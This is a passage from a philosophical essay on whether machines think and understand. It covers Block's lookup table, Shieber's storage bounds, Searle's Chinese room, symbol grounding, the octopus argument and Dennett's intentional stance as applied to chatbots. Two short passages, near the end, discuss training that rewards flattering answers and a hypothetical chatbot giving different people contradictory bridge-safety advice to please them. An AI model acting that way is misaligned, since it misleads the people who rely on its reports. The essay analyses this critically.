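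He then describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and uses the results to control a robot. The robot would behave as the person would. Simulating a second hour would take about as much work as simulating the first, so there would be no combinatorial explosion. Block still doubted that the computer would be thinking. This example is much more contentious than the table, because the simulation would reproduce everything that happened in the person's brain. According to Shieber, Block later said that the example went too far.

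The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes the limit on resources seriously in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Computer scientists call a program's use of resources polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the task, such as its square. Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a program that worked out its replies might need only polynomial resources. Aaronson finds it striking that, on this view, two systems with exactly the same outputs could differ in whether they have a mind because one of them is compact. This view is difficult to apply to an actual test, because growth rates describe what happens as conversations get longer, while any particular test has a fixed length and some finite table could always pass it. To rule out a table in practice, one needs to know how large the table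 could be.

### Ruling out a table from the outside

Shieber agrees with Block that the machine is logically possible and that passing a Turing test therefore cannot strictly prove intelligence. He asks whether a judge who accepts a tiny chance of error and one weak assumption about physics could still rule out a lookup table without opening the machine.

His model is the interactive proof, a technique from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering random questions. Suppose Peter says two huge networks have different shapes, and Victoria has no practical way to check. She secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles the labels on its points and asks Peter which one she started with. Peter can work out the answer if the shapes differ, but if they are the same, the scrambled copy matches both and he can only guess. If they repeat the test 20 times, his chance of guessing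 correctly every time is less than one in a million.

Shieber treats a Turing test in a similar way. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all the possible sequences of remarks. A judge picks k sequences at random, and the machine passes if it handles more than three-quarters of them. The probability that it passes by luck is then less than

e^(−k/16)

where e is about 2.718. More generally, if the machine can handle at most a fraction *l* of all sequences and the pass mark is *s*, the exponent is −k(s − l)²/2(1 − l). Putting in one half and three-quarters gives −k/16.

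With 100 sampled sequences, the chance of a false pass is at most about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is at most about 1 in 10²⁷. Shieber mistakenly gives 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300 sequences, where the formula gives about 1 in 10⁸. He adds that testing as many machines as there are people on Earth should produce no false passes, but for eight billion machines the formula only guarantees that the expected number is below about 60. His conclusion is still correct, because the formula overstates the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives e^(−k/8) for k sequences, or about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ for 300.

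This calculation deals with lucky guessing, but Block's machine does not guess. It has a reply for every sequence and would pass every time. Shieber then asks how much storage that would take. A table for only the questions a judge asks could be quite small. But the machine's makers don't know which questions the judge will pick, so the table has to cover a large share of all possible questions, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the test. If there is a limit to how much any machine can store, then beyond a certain length of conversation no table could be large enough.

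To find that length, Shieber uses a deliberately generous limit on storage. Quantum theory suggests that a bit cannot be stored in a space narrower than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. At that density, the accessible universe could hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about five bits per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 32. After about 130 words, there are more possible conversations than the universe could store. At a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute, that takes about 40 seconds.

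The number of possible conversations grows so fast with length that a much larger store could handle only slightly longer ones. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table could cover conversations of about four minutes. Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter, because work on quantum gravity indicates that a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

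Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, reworked the estimate. A table that filled the universe would be useless in conversation, since a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Once the replies have to arrive during the test, the store can only be as large as a signal could cross in that time. His calculations give these results:

| Size and density of the table | Longest conversation |
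|---|---|
| Fills the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, but replies arrive during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| Replies arrive during the test, storage limited by surface area | about 18 seconds |
| Radius of one mile, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber says that a memorising machine could last "no more than a few seconds". That fits the last row, which assumes roughly achievable storage. The limits set only by physics are closer to half a minute. By the same method, a two-terabyte lookup table, the size of the trillion-parameter model above, would last about 2.6 seconds, or roughly nine words.

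LLaMa-3.1-405B passed for human in Jones and Bergen's five- and fifteen-minute games. It has fewer than half a trillion parameters, so it could not have done this by looking up whole conversations in a table.

Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge samples at random from everything a person could say, but Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk. A machine that stored replies to popular questions might do well with such judges and need far less storage. Block similarly suggests that, because people misread questions, lose interest and ramble, a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a few small trees and some tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott replies that nobody has come close to building such a machine, and that tricks such as remembering the questioner's name hardly reduce a table of this size. His reply predates today's language models, but it still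 seems right about programs that consist of stored scripts and simple rules.

Shieber recognises that if a demonstrator asks only questions the program can already answer, the transcript may look impressive but prove nothing about the program's general capacity. He therefore thinks a Turing test convinces only the person who asks the questions. A later reader of the transcript has to trust that the questions were not chosen in advance. Much the same concern applies to a language model whose training data included the test questions.

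The judge also has to make sure the machine is working alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so that each judge has a sensible conversation with a human. The program uses the same method as Jones's in chess and, unlike Block's table, is easy to build.

If the questions are unpredictable and the machine has no outside help, a long and sensible conversation is strong evidence that it is not using a lookup table. It is reasonable to treat the conversation as evidence of intelligence too. Block's argument defeats the definition of intelligence by behaviour but does not weaken this evidence, because someone judging an actual machine can ignore a table too large for the universe. Shieber claims no more than this for his reply, and says that a different argument might still show that passing the test is not enough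 for intelligence. Searle's Chinese room is an attempt at such an argument, and it applies to compact programs too.

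## Can a machine that manipulates symbols grasp what they mean?

Suppose a man in a restaurant orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Anyone who hears this story can tell that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves that out. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale built programs that could answer questions about such stories, using stored "scripts" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this position "strong AI" and argued that it was false. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs only as useful tools for studying the mind.

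Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and could not tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, with rules in English that tell him how to match characters by their shapes and which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the papers contain a script, a story and questions, and the characters he passes back answer the questions. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and as good as those he gives when the people outside question him in English. But he understands the English questions and not a word of the Chinese ones. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it, because he is running the program.

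In 1984 he put the wider argument as three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They work on symbols by their shape, or *syntax*.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, so they have a meaning, or *semantics*.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.

It follows that no program is enough by itself for having a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that the room is meant to support the third premise.

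Block's argument counts only against one kind of program, the lookup table, but Searle's conclusion covers every program. He writes that "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer" will not be sufficient for understanding, because a person could follow them without understanding anything. Shieber's calculations about storage therefore don't affect Searle's argument. A language model runs on multiplications and additions that a person could in principle do on paper without knowing what language the text was in. A model that used a trillion parameters for each token would need about two trillion of these operations per token. A person doing one every ten seconds would take more than 600,000 years to produce a single token.

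Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allowed that people might build another one, perhaps out of different materials. But he argued that no machine could think merely by running a certain program.

### The systems reply

Most of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of what answers the questions, as a processor is only one part of a computer. On this view, the whole system understands, including the rule book, the stored characters and the notes he makes. Block, one of the first to make this reply, agreed with Searle that behaviour is not enough but rejected his view of programs.

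Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 short story *The Game* has the same structure. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The hero concludes that simulated thinking isn't thinking. A defender of the systems reply would say that questioning individual students about Portuguese is the wrong way to find out whether the whole system understands it.

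Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room, so that the whole system would be inside him. He still wouldn't know that a certain character stands for hamburgers. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand, nothing that is merely part of him does either.

The last step is doubtful. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of a cricketer's brain may solve equations that the cricketer could not. David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, asks what would happen if people asked the room how tall it was, what it had for breakfast and what it thought of Mao. The answers would not draw on Searle's height, breakfast or opinions. If anybody understood the Chinese, it would be a second person with different beliefs and memories, and we could learn nothing about that person from Searle's ignorance.

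Searle replies that a Chinese-speaking "subsystem" in his head would be nothing like the English-speaking one, which knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. The Chinese subsystem would have only rules about which symbol follows which. He adds that his critics' only reason to believe in a second understander is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He points out that his stomach also takes things in, processes them and puts things out, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

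Searle is right that good answers do not prove that anything besides him understands. But he needed to prove that nothing else does, and he can report only what *he* understands. The room therefore gives much less support than it seems to for the third premise, that syntax can't produce meaning. It is a vivid illustration for people who already believe the premise, but others can consistently go on doubting it.

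### The robot reply

The man in Searle's Chinese room has never seen anyone point at a hamburger and say the Chinese word for it. Supporters of the robot reply propose to provide this missing experience by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can learn what words stand for as a child does.

Searle first notes that this reply gives up strong AI, since it requires causal links to the world as well as the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. To him they are just more characters to process, so he understands no more than before.

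The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a little man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world. The failure of that link doesn't show that every link would fail, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were. Cole's point about the second person also applies here. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it may describe an old friend standing in front of it, while Searle, asked the same question by telephone, would describe four walls and a pile of instructions.

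The robot reply can accept all three of Searle's premises. It agrees that syntax alone is not enough for meaning but denies that the robot has only syntax. It then follows only that a program can't understand in isolation, which is a much weaker conclusion than most people draw from the Chinese room. To reach the stronger conclusion, Searle again has to argue from the fact that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese.

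### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. The critics argue that if she understands the story, the program must understand it too.

Searle imagines the man in the Chinese room operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and when the water has followed the same pattern as the neurons' firings, the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

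Searle began with something he could report about himself, that he didn't understand Chinese, but he now relies on an intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare this with someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. People may be equally bad at imagining what a hundred trillion valves could do.

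The rainstorm comparison also works only for some things. Searle himself says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", and a perfect simulation of an adding machine would calculate too. So the comparison can't settle whether a machine that simulates understanding really understands until we know whether understanding is more like rain or addition.

Other critics attack the first premise. A written program is purely formal, they argue, but a computer running it is a physical device with causes and effects. In David Chalmers's parody of the argument, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody shows that carrying out a program can produce properties that the written program lacks. But a cook who used sand would not get a cake, and Searle's view is that the material matters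 for minds too. He pointed out that the same program could run on water pipes, or on stones and a roll of toilet paper.

In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn described an awkward consequence of Searle's view. If surgeons gradually replaced someone's neurons with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, the person would go on talking exactly as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this. He thought understanding was a biological phenomenon, like lactation, and left it to science to find out which properties of the brain produce it. Until someone does, nobody can use his criterion to tell which machines have the causal powers that understanding requires.

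### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's example into a more specific problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains one unknown word using others, so the learner keeps moving from word to word without ever reaching the things the words stand for.

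Harnad's solution was to connect some words to perception. A child who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a striped horse", and can recognise a zebra without having seen one before. Most words could therefore get their meaning from other words, as long as the chain of definitions ends in the ability to recognise things. Harnad accepts Searle's case against the systems reply but is much more sympathetic to the robot reply. He later argued that even a well-grounded robot might lack the *feeling* of understanding, which raises the separate question of consciousness.

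Language models turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adjust it to its context, so "play" has different numbers in "the children play" and "a theatrical play". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces the method to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. A model trained on engineering reports will give "girder" and "beam" similar vectors. These vectors are a far richer source of information than dictionary entries, but Harnad's question still applies, because all of that information concerns which words occur near which other words.

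### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, and a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text.

Their example has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it excels at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will reply to most messages. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. In the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the question is whether O could pose as B indefinitely without making A suspicious.

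O, the octopus, can handle small talk. Then A builds a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for making one and asks what B thinks. O might get by with a vague compliment of the sort B used to send, but it could not build the catapult or report how well it worked. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for advice. O is supposed to fail here, because a compliment won't do and it can't work out what to say from the old messages.

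O fails partly because A and B never discussed bears. A chatbot's training text, however, is full of bears, sticks and advice about both. Current chatbots can give sensible answers to A's message, and they can criticise the design of a catapult. The example has turned out to be a poor prediction of what systems trained mainly on text would be able to *say*.

O also could not recognise a bear if it saw one, even if it had read everything ever written about bears. This is a real gap, which Harnad would call a lack of grounding. But people blind from birth have never seen a bear either, and they know what the word means. They have other senses, so the comparison shows only that no particular kind of experience is necessary to understand the word.

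Bender and Koller's main point is that O does not know what A *means*, however good its reply. This depends largely on their definition of meaning. If meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend, and the cable carries only the words, then O never receives what the speakers intend. Yet people often learn about things they can't observe from their effects. Seismologists worked out that the Earth's outer core is liquid from the way earthquake waves pass through the planet. What people intend affects what they write, so text might similarly contain enough evidence for a learner to work out what they mean. Bender and Koller could answer that seismologists already knew what a liquid was, while O would have to acquire all its concepts from the signals on the cable, and it is not obvious that anything could do this.

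In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and others described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a phrase that became the sceptics' slogan. They meant that a model stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models also produce text found nowhere in their training data, so the phrase is wrong if it means, as many people assume, that models only repeat what they have read. The original criticism could still be right, because a model that produces new sentences might still not know what they are about.

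### Images, code and action

Bender and Koller's argument applies to systems trained only to predict text, and few leading systems now fit that description. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), "LLM" can refer to any large model of the same general type that processes language, computer code, images or commands to other software.

Training on images with captions lets a model pick out bears in photographs, which O could not do. It connects the word "bear" to how bears look, and not only through other words. Searle would object that a picture reaches the computer as a list of numbers, so the man in the room would only get more symbols. But a human brain receives only nerve impulses from the eyes, and no single impulse means "bear". The inventor Ray Kurzweil used this point against Searle, arguing that if working with meaningless parts rules out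 understanding, brains can't understand either.

A model can come much closer to the things its symbols are about when the symbols are computer code, because a computer can carry out the instructions at once. When developers train a model by running the programs it writes and rewarding the ones that work, its training depends directly on what the code does. The octopus had no such check on what it said about the catapult. However, this training grounds symbols for things in a computer, such as loops and files, and not words for physical objects such as coconuts.

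Models that act get similar feedback on a wider range of tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary software that repeatedly calls the model, carries out its commands and returns the results. An agent that searches a website, finds the page missing and tries another address has a two-way causal connection with at least one part of the world. This is roughly what Fodor asked for, although for most agents that part of the world consists of other computers.

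These developments weaken the comparison between current systems and the octopus, but they don't settle whether the systems' words or internal states mean anything. Meaning requires more than a causal connection. Smoke is causally connected to fire, for example, but it can't represent fire incorrectly. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what else is necessary, and these accounts lead to different conclusions about language models.

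### Meaning from inferential role

On one account, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. To have the concept of a girder is, roughly, to be ready to infer that it holds something up, that it can crack and that overloading makes cracking more likely. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. They noted that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to what they refer to. People's writing contains a great deal of evidence about how their concepts are related, so a model could learn the roles of those concepts from text without seeing anything.

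This account fits the idea of understanding as a grasp of connections, and it is more convincing for abstract words than for words like "girder". Millière and Buckner point out that Block's 1986 version of the theory included links to perception and action in a concept's role. A model trained only on text lacks these links, except in a very stretched sense. The theory also has problems unrelated to machines. If every connection contributes to meaning, then learning one new fact about girders slightly changes the meaning of everything, and two people may never share a concept. It is also hard to work out from a pattern of inferences what would make a sentence true, since the same pattern might fit more than one set of things.

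### Meaning inherited from a community

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Someone who heard the name "Kripke" in conversation and wrongly believes he was a chemist can still use it to say something false about Kripke. The name refers to him because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who named him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that language models may belong to such chains, since their training text comes from people whose words refer to things.

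Kripke required each new speaker to *intend* to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that models are a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from the human text they learned from. They acknowledge that this view has trouble explaining how a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent names for its parts, because the model can't have inherited what those names refer to. They suggest that if attributing intentions to the model best explains such behaviour, we may say that it has them.

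The inheritance account plausibly explains why a chatbot's sentence about the girder is about girders, but referring to something is not enough for understanding it. The mayor who repeats that a bearing has seized also refers to the bearing, and so does a printed copy of the inspection report. Searle could accept the whole account, because the characters that leave his room do mean something to the people who read them, and he denied only that they meant anything to him.

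### Meaning from a history of selection

A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies but occasionally bees. If the brain state behind the snap represented whatever triggered it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore say that what a state represents depends on what it is for. Evolution kept the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, so when a bee triggers it, the frog has made a mistake. On this view, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and a process of selection kept the state for that reason.

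Training is also a form of selection, since it keeps the internal states that lower the penalty. But next-token prediction seems to select states for tracking *text*. A state that helped a model predict the word "rusted" would have lowered the penalty even if no bridge had ever rusted. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this difficulty the vector grounding problem, because it is Harnad's problem for systems that work with vectors instead of symbols.

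Mollo and Millière think that language models can overcome the grounding problem, mainly through the training that follows next-token prediction. When human raters prefer correct answers, training favours internal states that help the model get facts about the world right. Those states then have the function of tracking the facts, so the model can misrepresent them. Mollo and Millière add that next-token prediction alone may produce such states in limited domains. They also argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, so on their account adding them to a computer, as the robot reply proposes, would not by itself give its symbols meaning.

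Schüle disagrees about the importance of later training, arguing that it mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. He adds that earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities without it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because evolution can give an old structure a new function without changing it much, and training might do the same by keeping a state that would otherwise have faded.

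The raters are a more serious difficulty because they reward answers they *believe* are correct, and sometimes answers that flatter them or sound confident. Training may therefore select states for tracking what raters approve of, which often but not always agrees with the facts. Rewarding solutions to mathematics and programming problems avoids this when a program can check them, but it selects for success in those subjects rather than for accuracy about bridges. Experiments on a model's internal workings are needed to determine whether it contains states that track anything outside the text.

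### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Schank, whose work Searle originally criticised, had reached a similar conclusion by 2015, when he said that IBM's question-answering system Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

Bender maintains her view in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that readers supply the meaning. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), Harnad denies that ChatGPT understands but admits that its abilities surprised him. He suggests that regularities in language that emerge only in enormous quantities of text may help it do so well without direct grounding in the senses. He thus concedes a good deal about performance, since he once doubted that a machine could pass Turing's test without drawing on abilities to sense and act.

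Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a tendency they call "linguistic pareidolia". Just as people see faces in clouds, they perceive a mind behind any text that is fluent and responsive enough, even when they know a computer produced it. On the other side, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with language models. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that more consistent performance might only make the illusion stronger.

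Freire and colleagues' answer shows that a lasting impression that a machine understands is poor evidence that it does. But pareidolia isn't evidence against understanding either, because the habit that makes people see faces in clouds also makes them see real faces in a crowd. Freire and colleagues recognise this and do not claim that people are always wrong to attribute mental states to machines.

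Millière and Buckner conclude that which evidence matters depends on one's theory of meaning. Anyone who accepts the inheritance account can grant that a chatbot's words refer without examining the chatbot. On the inferential-role and selection accounts, whether a chatbot means anything by its words depends on what its internal states do and why training kept them. Two chatbots that gave the same report on the bridge might therefore differ in whether they meant anything by it.

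## Is it enough that a machine can be interpreted as a thinker?

Most people who play chess against a computer predict its moves by treating it as a player. They assume that it wants to win, so when its queen is under attack, they expect that it will probably move the queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if this way of predicting it works well and no simpler way captures the same pattern. Some of the theories of meaning in the previous section require something more, either in the system's internal states or in the history that produced them.

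### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the circuits and the laws of physics, which is reliable but far too slow to be practical. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the machine works as intended and predicts its moves by working through its program. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* attributes a goal and information about the board to the machine, and expects it to act rationally on them, without considering its circuits or program. This prediction can be wrong, since the machine may have a bug or miss a good move. But against a strong program, the intentional stance is usually the only method fast enough to be useful, even for its programmers.

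One can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Dennett sometimes extended it even to a thermostat, which "believes" that the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. But the rule "it turns on the heating below 18 degrees" predicts the thermostat's behaviour just as well. Dennett saw no sharp line between thermostats and people. Talk of beliefs becomes more useful as simpler descriptions become worse at predicting what a system will do.

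One objection is that a useful way of talking need not be true. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts two views of what it means to ask whether someone has a certain belief. Realists think it is like asking whether the person has a virus, which is an objective fact about their insides, while interpretationists think it is more like asking whether the person has style or talent. Dennett drew on both views, holding that beliefs are objective but can be discerned only by someone who takes the intentional stance.

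Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything on Earth by calculating the movements of particles. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to buy some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A Martian would need a gigantic calculation to predict the same thing, and would think the listener's success miraculous. If the usual road is closed, the husband takes another and still arrives. The Martian predicts every particle's movement correctly but misses this pattern. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that such patterns absorb physical variations "that might as well be considered random".

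In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that for a pattern to be real, some description of the data must be shorter than a list of every item in it. Geometry Matters illustrates this with checkerboard images that each take up 65 kilobytes. A computer can compress the cleanest image to one kilobyte but cannot compress the noisiest at all. Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but it is a fact that the chair will tip over if that point is no longer above its base.

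### What Davidson adds

Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how someone could interpret an unknown language. Suppose a speaker says a certain sentence whenever it rains. The interpreter can take it to mean "It's raining" only by assuming that the speaker usually notices the rain and says so. To work out what people mean, one has to assume that they are mostly right and consistent. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He held that a creature can have false beliefs only if most of its beliefs are true, so one that got nearly everything wrong would have no beliefs at all.

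Davidson's conditions for having beliefs are stricter than Dennett's. Beliefs have to come in networks, since nobody could believe that a bearing had seized without believing a good deal about metal and movement. A believer also has to grasp that a belief can be mistaken, and he thought this required language. A chess computer therefore fails his test, however well we can predict its moves by taking the intentional stance.

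Davidson also held that what a person's simplest beliefs are about depends on what has typically caused them. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he objected that typed messages hide the connections between words and things, which an interpreter needs to see. His most extreme example was the Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. It would talk as he did, but he argued that it would mean nothing by "house" because it had never encountered one. He therefore thought that two systems could have exactly the same dispositions while only one had thoughts.

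### "Now I can go on"

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein also turned attention away from what is hidden inside a person who understands. In one example, B watches A write down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says "Now I can go on." B may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply written 41 with a feeling that it was easy. Wittgenstein argued that none of these events is the understanding, because each could happen without it. For example, someone could think of the formula without knowing how to use it.

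On this account, B says "Now I can go on" to announce an ability, not to report an inner event. The statement is made true by what B can do next, in circumstances that include having learned some algebra. This fits Hills's list of what someone who understands an explanation can do, and it explains why the feeling of understanding is a poor test of understanding.

However, Wittgenstein also showed how hard it is to establish an ability from a sample of behaviour. He imagined a pupil who adds two correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Every answer up to 1,000 fitted both the ordinary rule and the pupil's. Wittgenstein thought that training and shared practice also mattered, so he was not offering a behavioural definition. Nor did he think that his view allowed for thinking machines. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes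 a remark from the 1930s in which he said that "A machine thinks" seemed nonsensical, as if someone had asked whether the number 3 had a colour.

### Does Block's machine have beliefs?

Block's lookup-table machine, which stores Aunt Bertha's replies in advance, is an awkward case for Dennett. An interpreter who credits the machine with Bertha's beliefs can predict its replies about as well as Bertha's own. The alternative is to consult the table, which has some 10⁷⁵⁰ paths. By the test in *Real Patterns*, the description in terms of beliefs is far better. The case for calling the machine a believer even seems to get stronger as the table gets bigger.

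Dennett's limit on resources was meant to exclude the lookup-table machine, but it does so only if the mechanism itself has to be compact. If only the interpreter's description has to be compact, the view remains purely about behaviour, but the machine passes. A defender who requires a compact mechanism accepts Block's psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, and so can't also hold that the pattern in the behaviour is all that matters.

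The concession is small, though, because it only rules out relying on a gigantic list and leaves open how the machine should work. An interpretationist can instead accept that the imaginary machine has beliefs and go on judging actual machines as before, since no such list could exist in practice. I think most people would find it harder to accept that the imaginary machine has beliefs than to make the concession.

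Davidson can exclude the machine for a different reason, because it has never had any contact with the things it talks about. But this reason doesn't depend on the machine looking up its replies, and it would exclude the Swampman too.

### Taking chatbots at face value

Language models are far too small to be lookup tables of this kind, so interpretationists can't dismiss them on those grounds. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) makes the boldest case for crediting them with minds, arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans.

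Cappelen and Dever start from what any user can observe. When someone asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, it answers "Madrid". Answering a question normally involves understanding it and knowing the answer, and knowledge and action in turn involve beliefs and intentions. If Claude answered without knowing, they argue, its long run of correct answers would look like an unexplained fluke.

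They treat this behaviour as evidence of a mind, whereas Dennett holds that having a mind consists in behaving this way. The mere possibility of Block's machine therefore doesn't refute their view, but their case depends on how strong the evidence is.

Cappelen and Dever think that being interpretable as a thinker is very strong evidence of being one, because people are excellent at detecting minds. They say we are more likely to be wrong about whether a bird is a robin than about whether it has a mind. But people built up this record in a world where everything that talked fluently was human, so a detector that responded only to fluent talk would have done just as well. Talking machines would show whether people detect minds or only fluent talk, and people's record with them is worse. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges took ELIZA, rather than a real person, to be the human in 23% of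 games.

Much also depends on how hard the interpreter tries to make the interpretation fail. Rapaport takes up Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". A user who accepts a chatbot's answer and moves on has adopted the intentional stance but has done little to test it.

### Beliefs, desires and unstable answers

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 article in *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein take a more cautious approach, asking whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for beliefs, desires and intentions. An interpretationist attributes these states together. Desires are the goals that a system's actions promote, and beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. An interpreter therefore has little basis for attributing beliefs or desires to a system that does nothing.

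Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that producing text is too limited to count as action, because a person who could act only by typing could obviously still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers after playing the other side.

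Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change course when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in one file, wants the tests to pass and intends to rewrite a function. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications:

- **The goals come from the user.** This seems the weakest of the three, because employees also get many of their goals from someone else.
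- **Each session starts afresh, without memories of the last.** But a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs, and developers can give an agent saved notes.
- **The agent's tendencies may be a patchwork.** Its first training, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all push on its behaviour, with no clear order of priority among them.

The third complication leads to instability, which they consider potentially the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a question can change how a model behaves. Suppose a chatbot tells an anxious resident that a bridge must close today, but tells a mayor who dreads the traffic that it can safely stay open until autumn. If an engineer did this, we would suspect her of telling people what they wanted to hear, and we could see whether she drove across the bridge herself, but we can't check a chatbot that only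 converses in this way.

Unstable answers are a particular problem for interpretationism, which justifies attributing beliefs by how much behaviour they capture in a short description. If every rewording of a question requires a new set of beliefs, the description keeps growing until the interpreter is compiling her own lookup table. The principle of charity also fails, because no single set of beliefs makes the answers mostly consistent.

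Some of chatbots' inconsistency comes from picking words partly at random. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that this undermines attempts to measure how confident a model is. One could ask the same question a hundred times and count how often each answer appears, but the count depends on settings that the user can change. Turning down the randomness would make the model look surer of everything without changing what it has learned.

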